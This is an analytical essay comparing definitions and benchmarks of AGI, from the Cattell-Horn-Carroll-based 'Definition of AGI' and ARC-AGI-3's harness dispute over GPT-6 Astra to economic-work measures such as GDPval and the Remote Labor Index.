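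In 2023, *Levels of AGI* compared systems with a different group of skilled adults for each task, whereas the 2026 framework uses a single cross-section of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The new framework lists legal knowledge under memory, and a system needs only a little of it to beat the median adult in this cross-section, but far more to beat the median person with legal skills. The 50th percentile in the 2026 framework can therefore be a much lower standard than in the 2023 grid, and a claim that a system is "above the human median" means little unless the comparison group is specified.

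The kind of task has changed too. In 2023 Morris and colleagues wanted tasks that people value in real life, which usually draw on many abilities at once. Burnell and colleagues want many tasks that each isolate one faculty, so that a failure shows which faculty the system lacks. Tools make a faculty harder to isolate. For example, a test of historical knowledge no longer measures a system's memory if the system may search the internet. Burnell and colleagues recommend separate trials in realistic working conditions for any system that somebody plans to deploy.

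The framework does not yet supply the tests that the 2023 grid lacked, and its three published profiles describe imaginary systems. Burnell and colleagues consider existing benchmarks insufficient. They say that useful ones exist for problem solving, perception and world knowledge, but that large gaps remain in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good benchmarks are also public, so the answers may be in models' training data. The researchers are working with academics on private benchmarks.

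Even if a system scored at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties, they would want to examine it further, because no practical sample of people covers the full range of human ability. They have settled mainly how to organise the tasks and whom to compare the system with.

### The well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* goes further by scoring real models. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. The theory is based on over a century of factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly and treats each group as evidence of one underlying ability. It arranges abilities in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as working memory below it, and dozens of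 narrow ones at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests now follow the theory. Kevin McGrew, one of its developers, co-wrote the paper.

The adaptation for AI has ten broad domains, each worth ten points, and a system that scores 100 is AGI. The equal weights are a choice in favour of breadth. Hendrycks's team measured GPT-5 and its 2023 predecessor, GPT-4:

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
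| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Testers divide each domain into narrower abilities and usually decide whether the system has shown each one. Science is worth two points. A system can show proficiency in a subject by getting a top mark in the Advanced Placement exam, which American secondary-school students take, as long as it has not simply memorised the answers. Proficiency in one of physics, chemistry and biology earns one point and proficiency in any two earns both, so a system that knows no biology can get full marks for science.

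The rules for commonsense are stricter. The system must score above 85% on a set of questions about everyday physical situations and above 80% on another about moral judgements. It can't use a search engine, and it gets no partial credit. For writing, a score of 4 out of 6 on essays from an American postgraduate admissions test earns all three points.

These pass marks are fixed numbers rather than percentiles from a sample of well-educated adults who took the whole test. Burnell and colleagues cite the definition as an example of earlier work and complain that existing efforts lack robust comparisons with human performance. The complaint seems fair. A top mark in an Advanced Placement exam often puts a student at about the 80th percentile or better of those who sit it, but not every item has such a figure. Hendrycks's team concede that a score of 100 represents someone highly proficient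 in everything the test covers, which is a good deal more than having a degree. Many graduates would lose points, for instance under auditory processing, where one of the abilities is keeping a musical beat.

### The zero for memory

GPT-5 more than doubled GPT-4's total but still scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep new information from recent experience. Neither model had any appreciable ability to do ordinary tasks such as recalling an address from earlier in the day, or the name of somebody it met or the ending of a draft novel it read the day before. Both models earned their four points for retrieval by quickly producing facts and ideas from their training, but they earned nothing for accuracy because they often made things up.

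Hendrycks's team warn that users may not notice these weaknesses, because developers compensate for them with other strengths. A model with a large context window, the amount of text it can handle at once, can reread a whole set of documents in every session instead of remembering them. Search tools can also cover for unreliable recall. The team call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that rereading is expensive and breaks down on tasks that take days or weeks to build up context. People also use notebooks, which work well as memory for many purposes, but unlike these models they remember having written in them.

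Hendrycks's team computed both profiles themselves, testing GPT-5 in its automatic mode. The *Definition of AGI* website uses the same two models as examples, and there appears to be no published profile of a 2026 model. The zero for memory is therefore a finding about GPT-5 in 2025, not about later systems. Anyone can produce a new profile, because the definition consists of task descriptions with examples rather than a fixed set of questions. However, two graders can reach different totals for the same model, and readers must then decide whose judgement to trust.

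### Full marks in nine domains and zero in the tenth

A system with full marks in nine domains and zero for long-term memory storage would total 90%. Hendrycks's team use almost this case to warn against relying on their own total. They say such a system would have a kind of amnesia despite its high score, so testers should publish the whole profile. The same system would score zero if the domain scores were combined using the geometric mean or the minimum.

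A small change to the tenth score makes a surprising difference.

| Score in the tenth domain | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 90.1 | 63.1 | 9.2 | 1 |
| 10% | 91 | 79.4 | 52.6 | 10 |
| 50% | 95 | 93.3 | 90.9 | 50 |

Raising a score from 0% to 1% increases the geometric mean more than raising it from 1% to 100%. That would be reasonable if testers could measure a zero exactly, but they cannot. Hendrycks's team give current models 0% for memory storage in their tables and describe the result as "near 0%" in their discussion. This difference is negligible for most purposes, but it can change the geometric mean greatly.

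The main alternative, from October 2025, is the coherence score that Fourati prefers, which averages the results for every exponent from −1 (the harmonic mean) to 1 (the arithmetic mean):

Coherence score = ½ ∫ M(r) dr, from r = −1 to r = 1

M(r) is the average of the ten scores with exponent r. For the two profiles above, with GPT-5's total taken as 58, the formula gives these results:

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Coherence score |
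|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 16 | 24 |

Both models look much further from AGI on the coherence score, but the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 looks larger. GPT-5's arithmetic mean is about twice GPT-4's, while its coherence score is more than three times as high. Fourati also considered a successor identical to GPT-5 except for a score of 30% for memory storage. Its arithmetic mean would be only three points higher, but its geometric mean would rise from 16 to about 55.

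GPT-5's geometric mean of 16 depends heavily on the tiny number that Fourati substitutes for zero. If he had used 1%, it would have been about 39. The coherence score is more stable because it covers many exponents, which is a good reason to prefer it to the geometric mean. Leaving the zero as a zero would lower the coherence score only from 24 to about 22.

The coherence score also gives odd results. The system with nine full marks and a zero gets about 36. So does a system that scores 36% in every domain, because any kind of average of ten equal scores is that same score. It is hard to see why the two should count as equally close to AGI when the first would match a well-educated adult at nearly everything except remembering the previous day and the second would be mediocre in every domain.

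The result also depends on how finely the abilities are divided. Fourati recalculated each domain score as the geometric mean of its narrower abilities. GPT-5's score for auditory processing fell from 60% to nearly zero because, despite full marks for recognising speech, it scored zero for rhythm, musical judgement and telling similar speech sounds apart. Its score for on-the-spot reasoning fell from 70% to 19%. Fourati concludes that even 24% is too generous. However, strict averages may be unreasonable for such narrow abilities, since a person who follows speech perfectly but has no sense of rhythm or pitch would score almost as badly.

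As outside support, Fourati notes that GPT-5's 24% is close to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles on which two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on a collection of hard reasoning problems. Two near matches are weak evidence, because a model's score on any test depends on how difficult the designers made the test.

Fourati also applied the method to 17 ordinary benchmarks and gave Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, a coherence score of 67%. This does not show that Gemini 3 Pro is far ahead of GPT-5, which scored 24%, because the tasks were different. The benchmarks include coding, mathematics and long documents, but none requires a system to remember an earlier session, so the score does not penalise a weakness in that ability. He cautions that a score of this kind applies only to the abilities tested.

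The dispute over how to combine domain scores matters less for deciding whether a system is AGI than for measuring progress. *A Definition of AGI* requires a score of 100, and a system can average 100 only by getting full marks in every domain. The arithmetic mean, the geometric mean, the coherence score and the minimum therefore all identify the same systems as AGI. They can give different results below 100, so the choice between them matters when someone calls a system "57% of the way to AGI", or lowers the pass mark to 90 or 95 because 100 excludes too many people.

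### Human tests and machine abilities

The main objection to borrowing tests from psychology is that they may not measure the same ability in a machine as in a person, which would be a failure of construct validity. Morris and colleagues raised this objection in 2023 and warned that researchers should check whether human tests suit computers before using them in an AGI benchmark. Psychologists learned what the tests measure by studying people, and people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others. This pattern does not hold in the same way for machines, since GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories.

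GPT-4 got full marks for writing essays but scored zero on recognising letters, a set of tasks that includes finding the missing letter in "do_r". In a person, failing these tasks would suggest an inability to read. GPT-4 failed them because it receives text in chunks that are often whole words, so it has trouble with individual letters. Its zero therefore mainly reflects how it takes in text rather than whether it can read.

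Working-memory tests designed for people can miss differences between language models. People find it hard to hold a list of digits in mind, so the length of the list they can recall indicates their capacity. A language model still has the list in its input when it answers. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks for working memory with text, yet Hendrycks's team blame GPT-4's "imprecise working memory" for some of its failures in reading and proofreading. They add that GPT-5's improvement with long texts appears in its reading score rather than its memory score.

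A program can also achieve a high score with a skill that is much more fragile than a person's. *What can the brain teach us about building artificial intelligence?* (2019) describes a program that had reached "human level" at the video game Breakout. Changing the screen's brightness badly damaged its play but did not affect people at all.

Hendrycks's team have several replies. They test many narrow abilities separately, so that a strength in one area is less likely to hide a weakness in another. They treat most datasets as necessary but not sufficient tests of an ability, so a system that passes one must still show that it can do the task in general. They say graders should reword questions or substitute similar ones to catch models that have trained on the answers. Because the definition describes tasks, graders can replace a poor test when a better one becomes available.

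These are good answers to memorisation, and rewording would probably have exposed the Breakout program. They work less well for the letter and digit tasks. GPT-4 would have failed any version of the letter task, and rewording a list of digits does not make it harder for a model to reread. The question in those cases is what a genuine pass or failure indicates about the system's other abilities. Hendrycks's team cite research showing that many AI abilities improve together as developers use more computing power in training. This suggests that machine abilities have some common structure, but does not show that it has the same ten parts as the human one.

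Burnell and colleagues face the same objection to their ten faculties and concede more of it. They expect that some aspects of human cognition will be irrelevant to machines and that machines will have abilities people lack. They defend the faculties as a practical starting point, and say that researchers still need to show how each one relates to performance on real tasks. Such evidence would largely answer the objection. If systems that score badly on planning also fail at long projects, the planning test is useful whether or not machines plan as people do.

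The 2019 source of the Breakout example responds to it with a more radical remedy. It would reserve the phrase "human level" for benchmarks that require a system to learn from a few examples, cope with conditions unlike those in its training, and take on new tasks.

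## Thresholds set on learning new tasks

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, proposed a similar definition of intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that high skill is weak evidence of intelligence because developers can produce it with unlimited training data or enough built-in knowledge. The resulting system can excel at any number of tasks and still be unable to do a new one.

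Suppose two people speak equally good Portuguese, and one took six months to learn it while the other took ten years. Most of us would call the first a better learner, unless she had grown up speaking Spanish. Chollet's measure makes both adjustments. In simplified form:

intelligence = average over tasks of (skill reached × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system knows before it starts, and experience is the practice or data it then gets. Generalisation difficulty is higher when the final test is less like the practice. Chollet expresses these quantities in terms of the lengths of computer programs, as Legg and Hutter did with their environments, so nobody can calculate exact values for a real system. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) simplifies the formula to learning speed divided by the experience, knowledge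 and built-in structure required. On this view, general intelligence is a matter of degree, and the formula has no pass mark.

Chollet chose humans as the reference group for benchmarking general AI, and wanted the AI to have a similar stock of basic knowledge. ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation he started with Mike Knoop in 2024, now defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

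One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, likes Chollet's definition of intelligence but doubts that everything people mean by the word reduces to efficient learning. The doubt is reasonable, because a system that started with every office skill but could learn nothing more would do badly on Chollet's measure and could still replace many office workers.

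### A criterion without a pass mark

Chollet's first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. The test-taker sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule and requires only simple ideas, such as objects and symmetry. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average.

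ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that language models took four years to get from 0% to 5% on ARC-AGI-1, and that a preview of OpenAI's o3 then scored 75.7% in December 2024, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of tasks in the same format, came out in March 2025. The winner of that year's competition scored only 24%, but about a year after the release leading models were easily passing existing benchmarks, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*.

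Chollet did not think o3 was AGI, because it still failed some very easy tasks. In the same post he said people will know AGI is here when creating tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI "becomes simply impossible".

The criterion does not specify any tasks or a score. Each benchmark is one attempt to find a gap between people and machines, and when a system closes that gap, designers look for another. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the third version of the ARC-AGI benchmark, calls the gap "definitionally a moving target".

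The requirement stays the same, and Chollet stated it in advance, although designing new tests may look like moving the goalposts. A practical advantage is that no company can train a model for a test that nobody has designed yet. The main difficulty, as with DeepMind's living benchmark, is knowing when to stop looking for easy tasks that a system fails. If designers no longer find any, they may only have run out of ideas or money. Or they may always find one more oddity, like GPT-4's trouble with missing letters, and postpone recognising AGI indefinitely over something trivial.

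Somebody could make the criterion usable by fixing the effort, for example at fifty designers and three months, and by counting a task as easy only if nine in ten adults solve it. But these requirements would give the criterion pass marks, which people could dispute.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. On each turn the player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours, and presses one of a few keys or selects a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so fast reactions do not help. The prompt states that the model is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but the model has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. It then has to plan a route to the goal. The games use no letters or numbers, and no conventions such as green for "go".

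Twenty-five of the 135 games are public. ARC Prize tests commercial models on another 55, which it calls semi-private because the models run on their developers' servers, where the games might leak. It keeps the last 55 for its competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

ARC Prize made them different because it believes models had been trained on puzzles like those in the earlier versions. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the ARC format, solve them, check the answers and train on millions of the results. While solving an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's colour code, in which 3 means green, although nothing in the prompt explained it. ARC Prize takes this as strong evidence that the model had trained on ARC data, whether or not Google intended it. Developers could apparently improve a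 model's score through such training, even though the test was meant to prevent that.

To set the human standard, ARC Prize paid 486 members of the public to try candidate games they had never seen. Ten people tried each game, and it was eligible if at least two of them finished every level. The claim that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3 therefore means that at least two people solved each game, not that a typical person can solve them all. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI, which benefits from a low human figure, estimates from official game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. Six or more people finished many of the games, but the rule admits a game that eight people in ten fail to finish, which is a generous reading of "easy for ordinary humans".

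### Scoring by the number of actions

The score for a level is

level score = (h ÷ a)²

where a is the number of actions the system took and h is the human baseline, the median number among the people who completed the level. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Only moves in the game count, so a model can think for as long as it likes between them. ARC Prize squares the ratio to penalise systems that try things blindly. It also limits the credit for beating the baseline, so that one lucky shortcut cannot carry a whole game.

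Later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the fifth for 5/15. Suppose the baseline is 20 actions on every level, and a system finishes the first four in 20, 25, 40 and 40 actions but never finishes the fifth. Its level scores are 100%, 64%, 25%, 25% and 0%, and its score for the game is 27%. The benchmark score is the mean over all the games.

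Unlike Chollet's criterion, ARC-AGI-3 has a fixed pass mark. A system beats the benchmark by matching the human baseline, on average, across private games it has not seen before.

Counting actions measures only the experience a system gets inside the game, which is one part of Chollet's formula. It leaves out everything the model learned in training, which is nearly all of a language model's experience. ARC Prize can't measure how much relevant practice a model has had, so it tries to address this by making the games unfamiliar. A model trained on thousands of similar games would look like a quick learner. The human figures have a milder version of the same problem, because some testers had presumably played a lot of video games.

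The choice of baseline changed which model led the launch results. In March, ARC Prize compared models with the second-best of the ten people and gave no credit for beating that person. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37%, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.25%. In April, ARC Prize published revised scores using the median, and Opus 4.6 led with 0.50% to Gemini's 0.40%. The change of leader hardly matters at such low scores, but a similar revision near a pass mark could change whether a model passes.

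### From 0.5% to 99.9%

New models did no better for a while after the launch. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported that both models still scored below half a per cent. Scores rose sharply over the summer, and on 3 September ARC Prize published two very different results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

| 2026 | Model | Score on the semi-private games |
|---|---|---|
| March, rescored in April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
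| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, when run with the Provider Adapter, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing more exploration than people even after they could finish the games. It now finds that leading models tend either to work out how a game functions and play it about as efficiently as a person, or not to work it out at all. If so, Astra's score of 62.7% probably reflects levels it never worked out more than levels it solved inefficiently.

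Astra's notes are some evidence that it was learning the games. It recorded objects, rules and unfinished plans in a shorthand it made up as it went along. In a separate trial that allowed it to run code, it wrote a program for navigating a maze, then added others for combat and for predicting where guards would walk. ARC Prize treats that trial as a test of the model and its tools together, because the human testers had no such aids.

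The machine was much less cost-efficient than the human testers. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid the testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted.

### What the model may remember

The two harnesses differ in what they preserve between requests to the model. ARC Prize originally wanted no harness on its official leaderboard because of what it found in early tests. A harness built by researchers at Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but left it at 0% on another. ARC Prize concluded that such a score mostly measures the ingenuity of the people who built the harness.

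But the model needs software to pass it the game, and in July OpenAI objected that ARC Prize's version handicapped the model. The software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, leaving only a record of past moves and brief notes. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, it also dropped the oldest part. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game afresh on every turn. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and a summary replaced the older material, which OpenAI calls compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

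ARC Prize then tested Astra in two setups. Its Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the visible notes it saves. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning, which ARC Prize cannot read, and compacts long conversations.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
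| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, but this hardly matters, since Astra's lowest score with the adapter was higher than its best score with the Standard harness. Comparisons between models are a bigger problem. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness.

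TNW also argues that an assembled system scored 99.9%, whereas OpenAI is selling a model. OpenAI argues that it uses retained reasoning and compaction both to train its models and to run them in ChatGPT and Codex. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the adapter as inaccessible to rival developers, while TNW says that it relies on documented features open to anyone. Both can be true, because rivals could use those features with OpenAI's models but would have to build an equivalent for their own models.

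The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people. It supplies memory but no strategies for playing the games, and the human testers also remembered what they had been thinking a move earlier. The Standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions. Perhaps it should, but that requires a particular kind of memory, and ARC Prize defines AGI by what a system can learn, without restricting how it remembers.

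The line between model and harness will probably move. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that the best harness ideas will be built into the products, as chain-of-thought reasoning was when it went from a prompting technique to OpenAI's o1. ARC Prize now reports both model and harness results, labelled as such. TNW reports that a harness from Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level, but does not say which games these were. If they were the public ones, the result means little, because ARC Prize has released a harness that scores 100% on those by replaying human moves.

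### After saturation

OpenAI's announcement of Astra quoted Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, as saying that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". But ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and had said at the launch that a perfect score would not be proof. The games are small, with fixed rules and goals, while the real world is open-ended. Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

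This is consistent with Chollet's description in the spring of any rapid improvement on ARC-AGI-3 as real progress towards AGI. It also fits an objection that Aguilera Briones made in June, before Astra, that tests of this kind may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. Aguilera Briones adds that Chollet's definition leaves open whether performing well when prompted is enough. ARC-AGI-3 partly addresses this because the player must discover the goal, though the prompt still includes an instruction to win.

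ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* already describes open-ended innovation as the subject of ARC-AGI-4. These are sensible things to measure, but neither is easy for ordinary people, so a test of them would depart from Chollet's criterion. If the designers were making this change because they could no longer find easy tasks that Astra fails, that would be a sign of AGI under the criterion. ARC Prize does not say that it has run out of such tasks. There may well be some in areas the series has never covered, such as remembering last week's conversation, and designers would need to look for them before using the criterion to judge whether Astra is AGI.

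## Thresholds set on economic work

OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which sets out the company's mission, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". An AI that could do most office work but never learn anything new might meet this definition, though it would score badly on Chollet's measure.

OpenAI has not always defined AGI in the same way. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", without mentioning work. The Charter's work-based definition is easier to test, because work usually leaves a product that somebody can inspect. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that chief executive Sam Altman published in April 2026 put less weight on AGI than the Charter did.

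Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, had proposed something similar in 2005. He wanted to replace Turing's conversation test with an "employment test", which MIRI considers more demanding than the robot college student test. A program passes if it can do the jobs people ordinarily do, and the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably is a measure of progress. The sample jobs on Nilsson's lecture slides include receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer and housekeeping cleaner.

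Nilsson's test requires acceptable work, while the Charter's requires better work than people do. A system that did every job slightly worse than the average employee, but well enough to keep the job, would pass Nilsson's test and fail the Charter's. A system that outperformed people at 60% of all work but was useless at the rest would pass only the Charter's.

### Most of which work?

Whether a system can do "most" economic work depends on the unit used to measure work. Suppose an economy has 100 workers who all work the same hours. Sixty do cleaning, building and care work for $30,000 a year each, thirty do office work for $60,000, and ten are specialists who earn $200,000. A system can do everything the office workers and specialists do, plus the paperwork that takes up a fifth of the other sixty workers' time.

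| Unit | Share the system can do |
|---|---|
| Whole jobs | 40% |
| Hours of work | 52% |
| Wages | 74% |

The system can do most of the work measured by hours or wages, but fewer than half of the jobs. If the list excludes physical work, the system can do everything left on it. The Charter does not mention physical work, so a plain reading includes it. Nilsson meant to include it, as his example of a cleaner shows.

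Neither definition limits how much the machine can cost. A machine that did a $30-an-hour job very well for $3,000 an hour would outperform people on quality, but no employer would want it.

The list of work also has to come from a particular year. Most Americans worked on farms in 1800, and tractors and combine harvesters now do most of that work better than people can. Farm machinery would therefore come close to meeting a threshold based on work in 1800, although nobody considers it AGI. If the list is kept up to date, the threshold moves further away as machines improve, because people move into jobs that machines cannot do, and the work that machines do well gets cheaper and so makes up less of the economy's value.

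*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI may break this pattern. Electronic calculators replaced the people who did sums for a living, but could not do the jobs those people moved on to. An AI that could do all current remote work, without having been fitted to the test, would probably have enough general ability to take on new jobs as they appeared, so a fixed list would be good enough. This argument seems right for a single system but much weaker for a collection of specialised ones, which the Charter's plural "systems" does not exclude.

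### GDPval

OpenAI released its own measure of economic work, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), in September 2025. It covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and accountants, that together earn about $3 trillion a year. These are the highest-earning occupations that consist mainly of digital work in the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of American GDP. An occupation counted as mainly digital if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by importance and frequency, were digital.

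Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. The tasks, such as preparing a price quotation or an investigator's report, take a professional about seven hours on average. For 220 of them, other experts in the same occupation compare the model's work with a professional's without being told which is which. The comparison is not perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Two experts agree 71% of the time.

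The best model at the launch, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. By February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had the top score, 74%, according to Brand and Burnham's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI. Experts preferred the model's work in 60% of comparisons, rated 14% as ties, and preferred the professional's work in 26%.

On a literal reading, GPT-5.2 Pro outperformed humans at most of the economically valuable work in GDPval, but the choice of tasks is the reason not to call it AGI on this evidence. Patwardhan and colleagues left out manual labour, work that needs conversations with other people, and work that depends on tacit knowledge or a company's own software. Each task also comes with full instructions. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their length, so that it had to work out where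 to find data and how to approach the problem.

The Charter also requires a high degree of autonomy, and Patwardhan and colleagues provide figures that show how much this matters. Suppose an expert lets a model try a task, reviews the result and redoes the work if it is not good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w)H

GPT-5 took between four and five minutes on a task that an expert would need 404 minutes to do without AI. The expert then spent 109 minutes reviewing the model's work, which had a 39% chance of being better than the expert's own. If the expert does the task themselves whenever the model's work is not better, the expected time is about 360 minutes. A model that was 90 times faster than the expert therefore saved only about a tenth of the expert's time. To save any time, a model's work must be better than the expert's more than about 28% of the time. GPT-4o's was better only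 12.5% of the time, so using it made the expert slower.

At GPT-5.2 Pro's win rate, the same formula gives a saving of about a third, if the other quantities stay the same. Even a model that always won would make the work less than four times faster, because somebody would still spend 109 minutes checking its output. The formula also leaves out the harm from catastrophic errors. Experts judged that about 3% of GPT-5's losing responses would have been catastrophic in real use, for instance by giving a wrong diagnosis.

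### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published their measure a month after GDPval. It consists of 240 freelance projects, most of which people had completed for clients on the platform Upwork. One required a 3D model and animations of a pair of earbuds, and another an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for specified instruments. The average project took 29 hours and cost $633, though the median price was $200.

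The AI gets the client's brief and files, and three human evaluators judge whether its work is at least as good as the freelancer's and whether "a reasonable client" would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass by majority vote. Evaluators agreed on about 94% of these judgements, but agreement was easier to reach because nearly all the AI's work failed when the researchers measured this.

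| Date | Highest-scoring system | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November figure comes from the ranking of 10 November, as reported by the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen in *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). GPT-6 Astra is third with 20.8%, far below its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI linked the model with AGI, but its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives no score for GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economic work, although it includes a table of professional benchmarks.

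The Center for AI Safety says the automation rate is doubling every three months, which fits the first and last rows of the table. But some of the increase comes from better elicitation. Brand and Burnham report that the original tests gave models one hour per project and computers without much of the relevant software. The Center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July a model had up to 24 hours, over 30 professional programs, and a second AI that criticised its work until it improved. It is hard to say how much of the rise from 2.5% these changes explain. They can't explain the gap between Fable 5 and the older Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 8.3% in the same round of tests, although Fable 5 also had three times the budget per project.

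The choice of unit makes a difference here too. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but these accounted for $1,720 of the $143,991 that all the projects had cost, or 1.2%. Mazeika and colleagues also publish a measure that takes account of the AI's own cost. They assign each project to the cheapest worker, human or machine, that can complete it, and calculate how far the cost of the whole bundle falls:

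autoflation = 1 − (cost with the cheapest worker ÷ cost with humans only)

Suppose three projects cost $200, $600 and $1,200, and an AI can do the first two for $50 each. The automation rate is 67%, but the cost of the bundle falls from $2,000 to $1,300, so autoflation is 35%. Because the bundle is fixed, automated work stays in the measure even as its price falls. Autoflation thus addresses two of the Charter's omissions, the price and the year.

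### Why the two scores are so far apart

In February 2026 the top scores were 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. Both tests compare a model's work with a professional's and count ties in the model's favour, so the scoring is probably not the main cause of the gap between them.

Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* suggests that GDPval's tasks are well specified while freelance briefs are not. GPT-5's trouble with shortened instructions partly supports this. However, Mazeika and colleagues checked that each freelance brief and its files contained enough information to finish the project, and Brand and Burnham group GDPval and the freelance test together on this point because both provide only what the task needs.

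Length is another possible explanation, since the freelance projects take about four times as long as GDPval's tasks, but the evidence is mixed. Models did worse on GDPval's longer tasks, while the Center for AI Safety found that success on its own projects stayed flat or rose slightly with the time a human had needed. Current models can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled musician can do quickly.

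The remaining explanations are the kind of work, which seems to me the best one, and the software. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, with text or office files as the product. The Remote Labor Index selects projects that evaluators can judge by looking or listening, so it includes a lot of video, design, architecture and 3D modelling. Models were much weaker at this kind of work. They also had to use substitutes for programs such as Photoshop, which did not run on the test computers.

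Results from a third benchmark, APEX-Agents, suggest that GDPval's tidy task materials also help models. APEX-Agents uses tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law that take an expert about two hours, but the relevant documents are mixed in with duplicates and files from unrelated projects. The top score in February was 30%. The comparison with GDPval is imperfect because the designers of APEX-Agents also revised its tasks to make them harder for models.

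Neither of the two main tests comes close to sampling all economic work. The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and leaves out tutoring, teamwork and anything else that requires talking to the client. Brand and Burnham expect that if AI systems achieved near-perfect scores, workers would still have jobs but would delegate and check more, as programmers already do.

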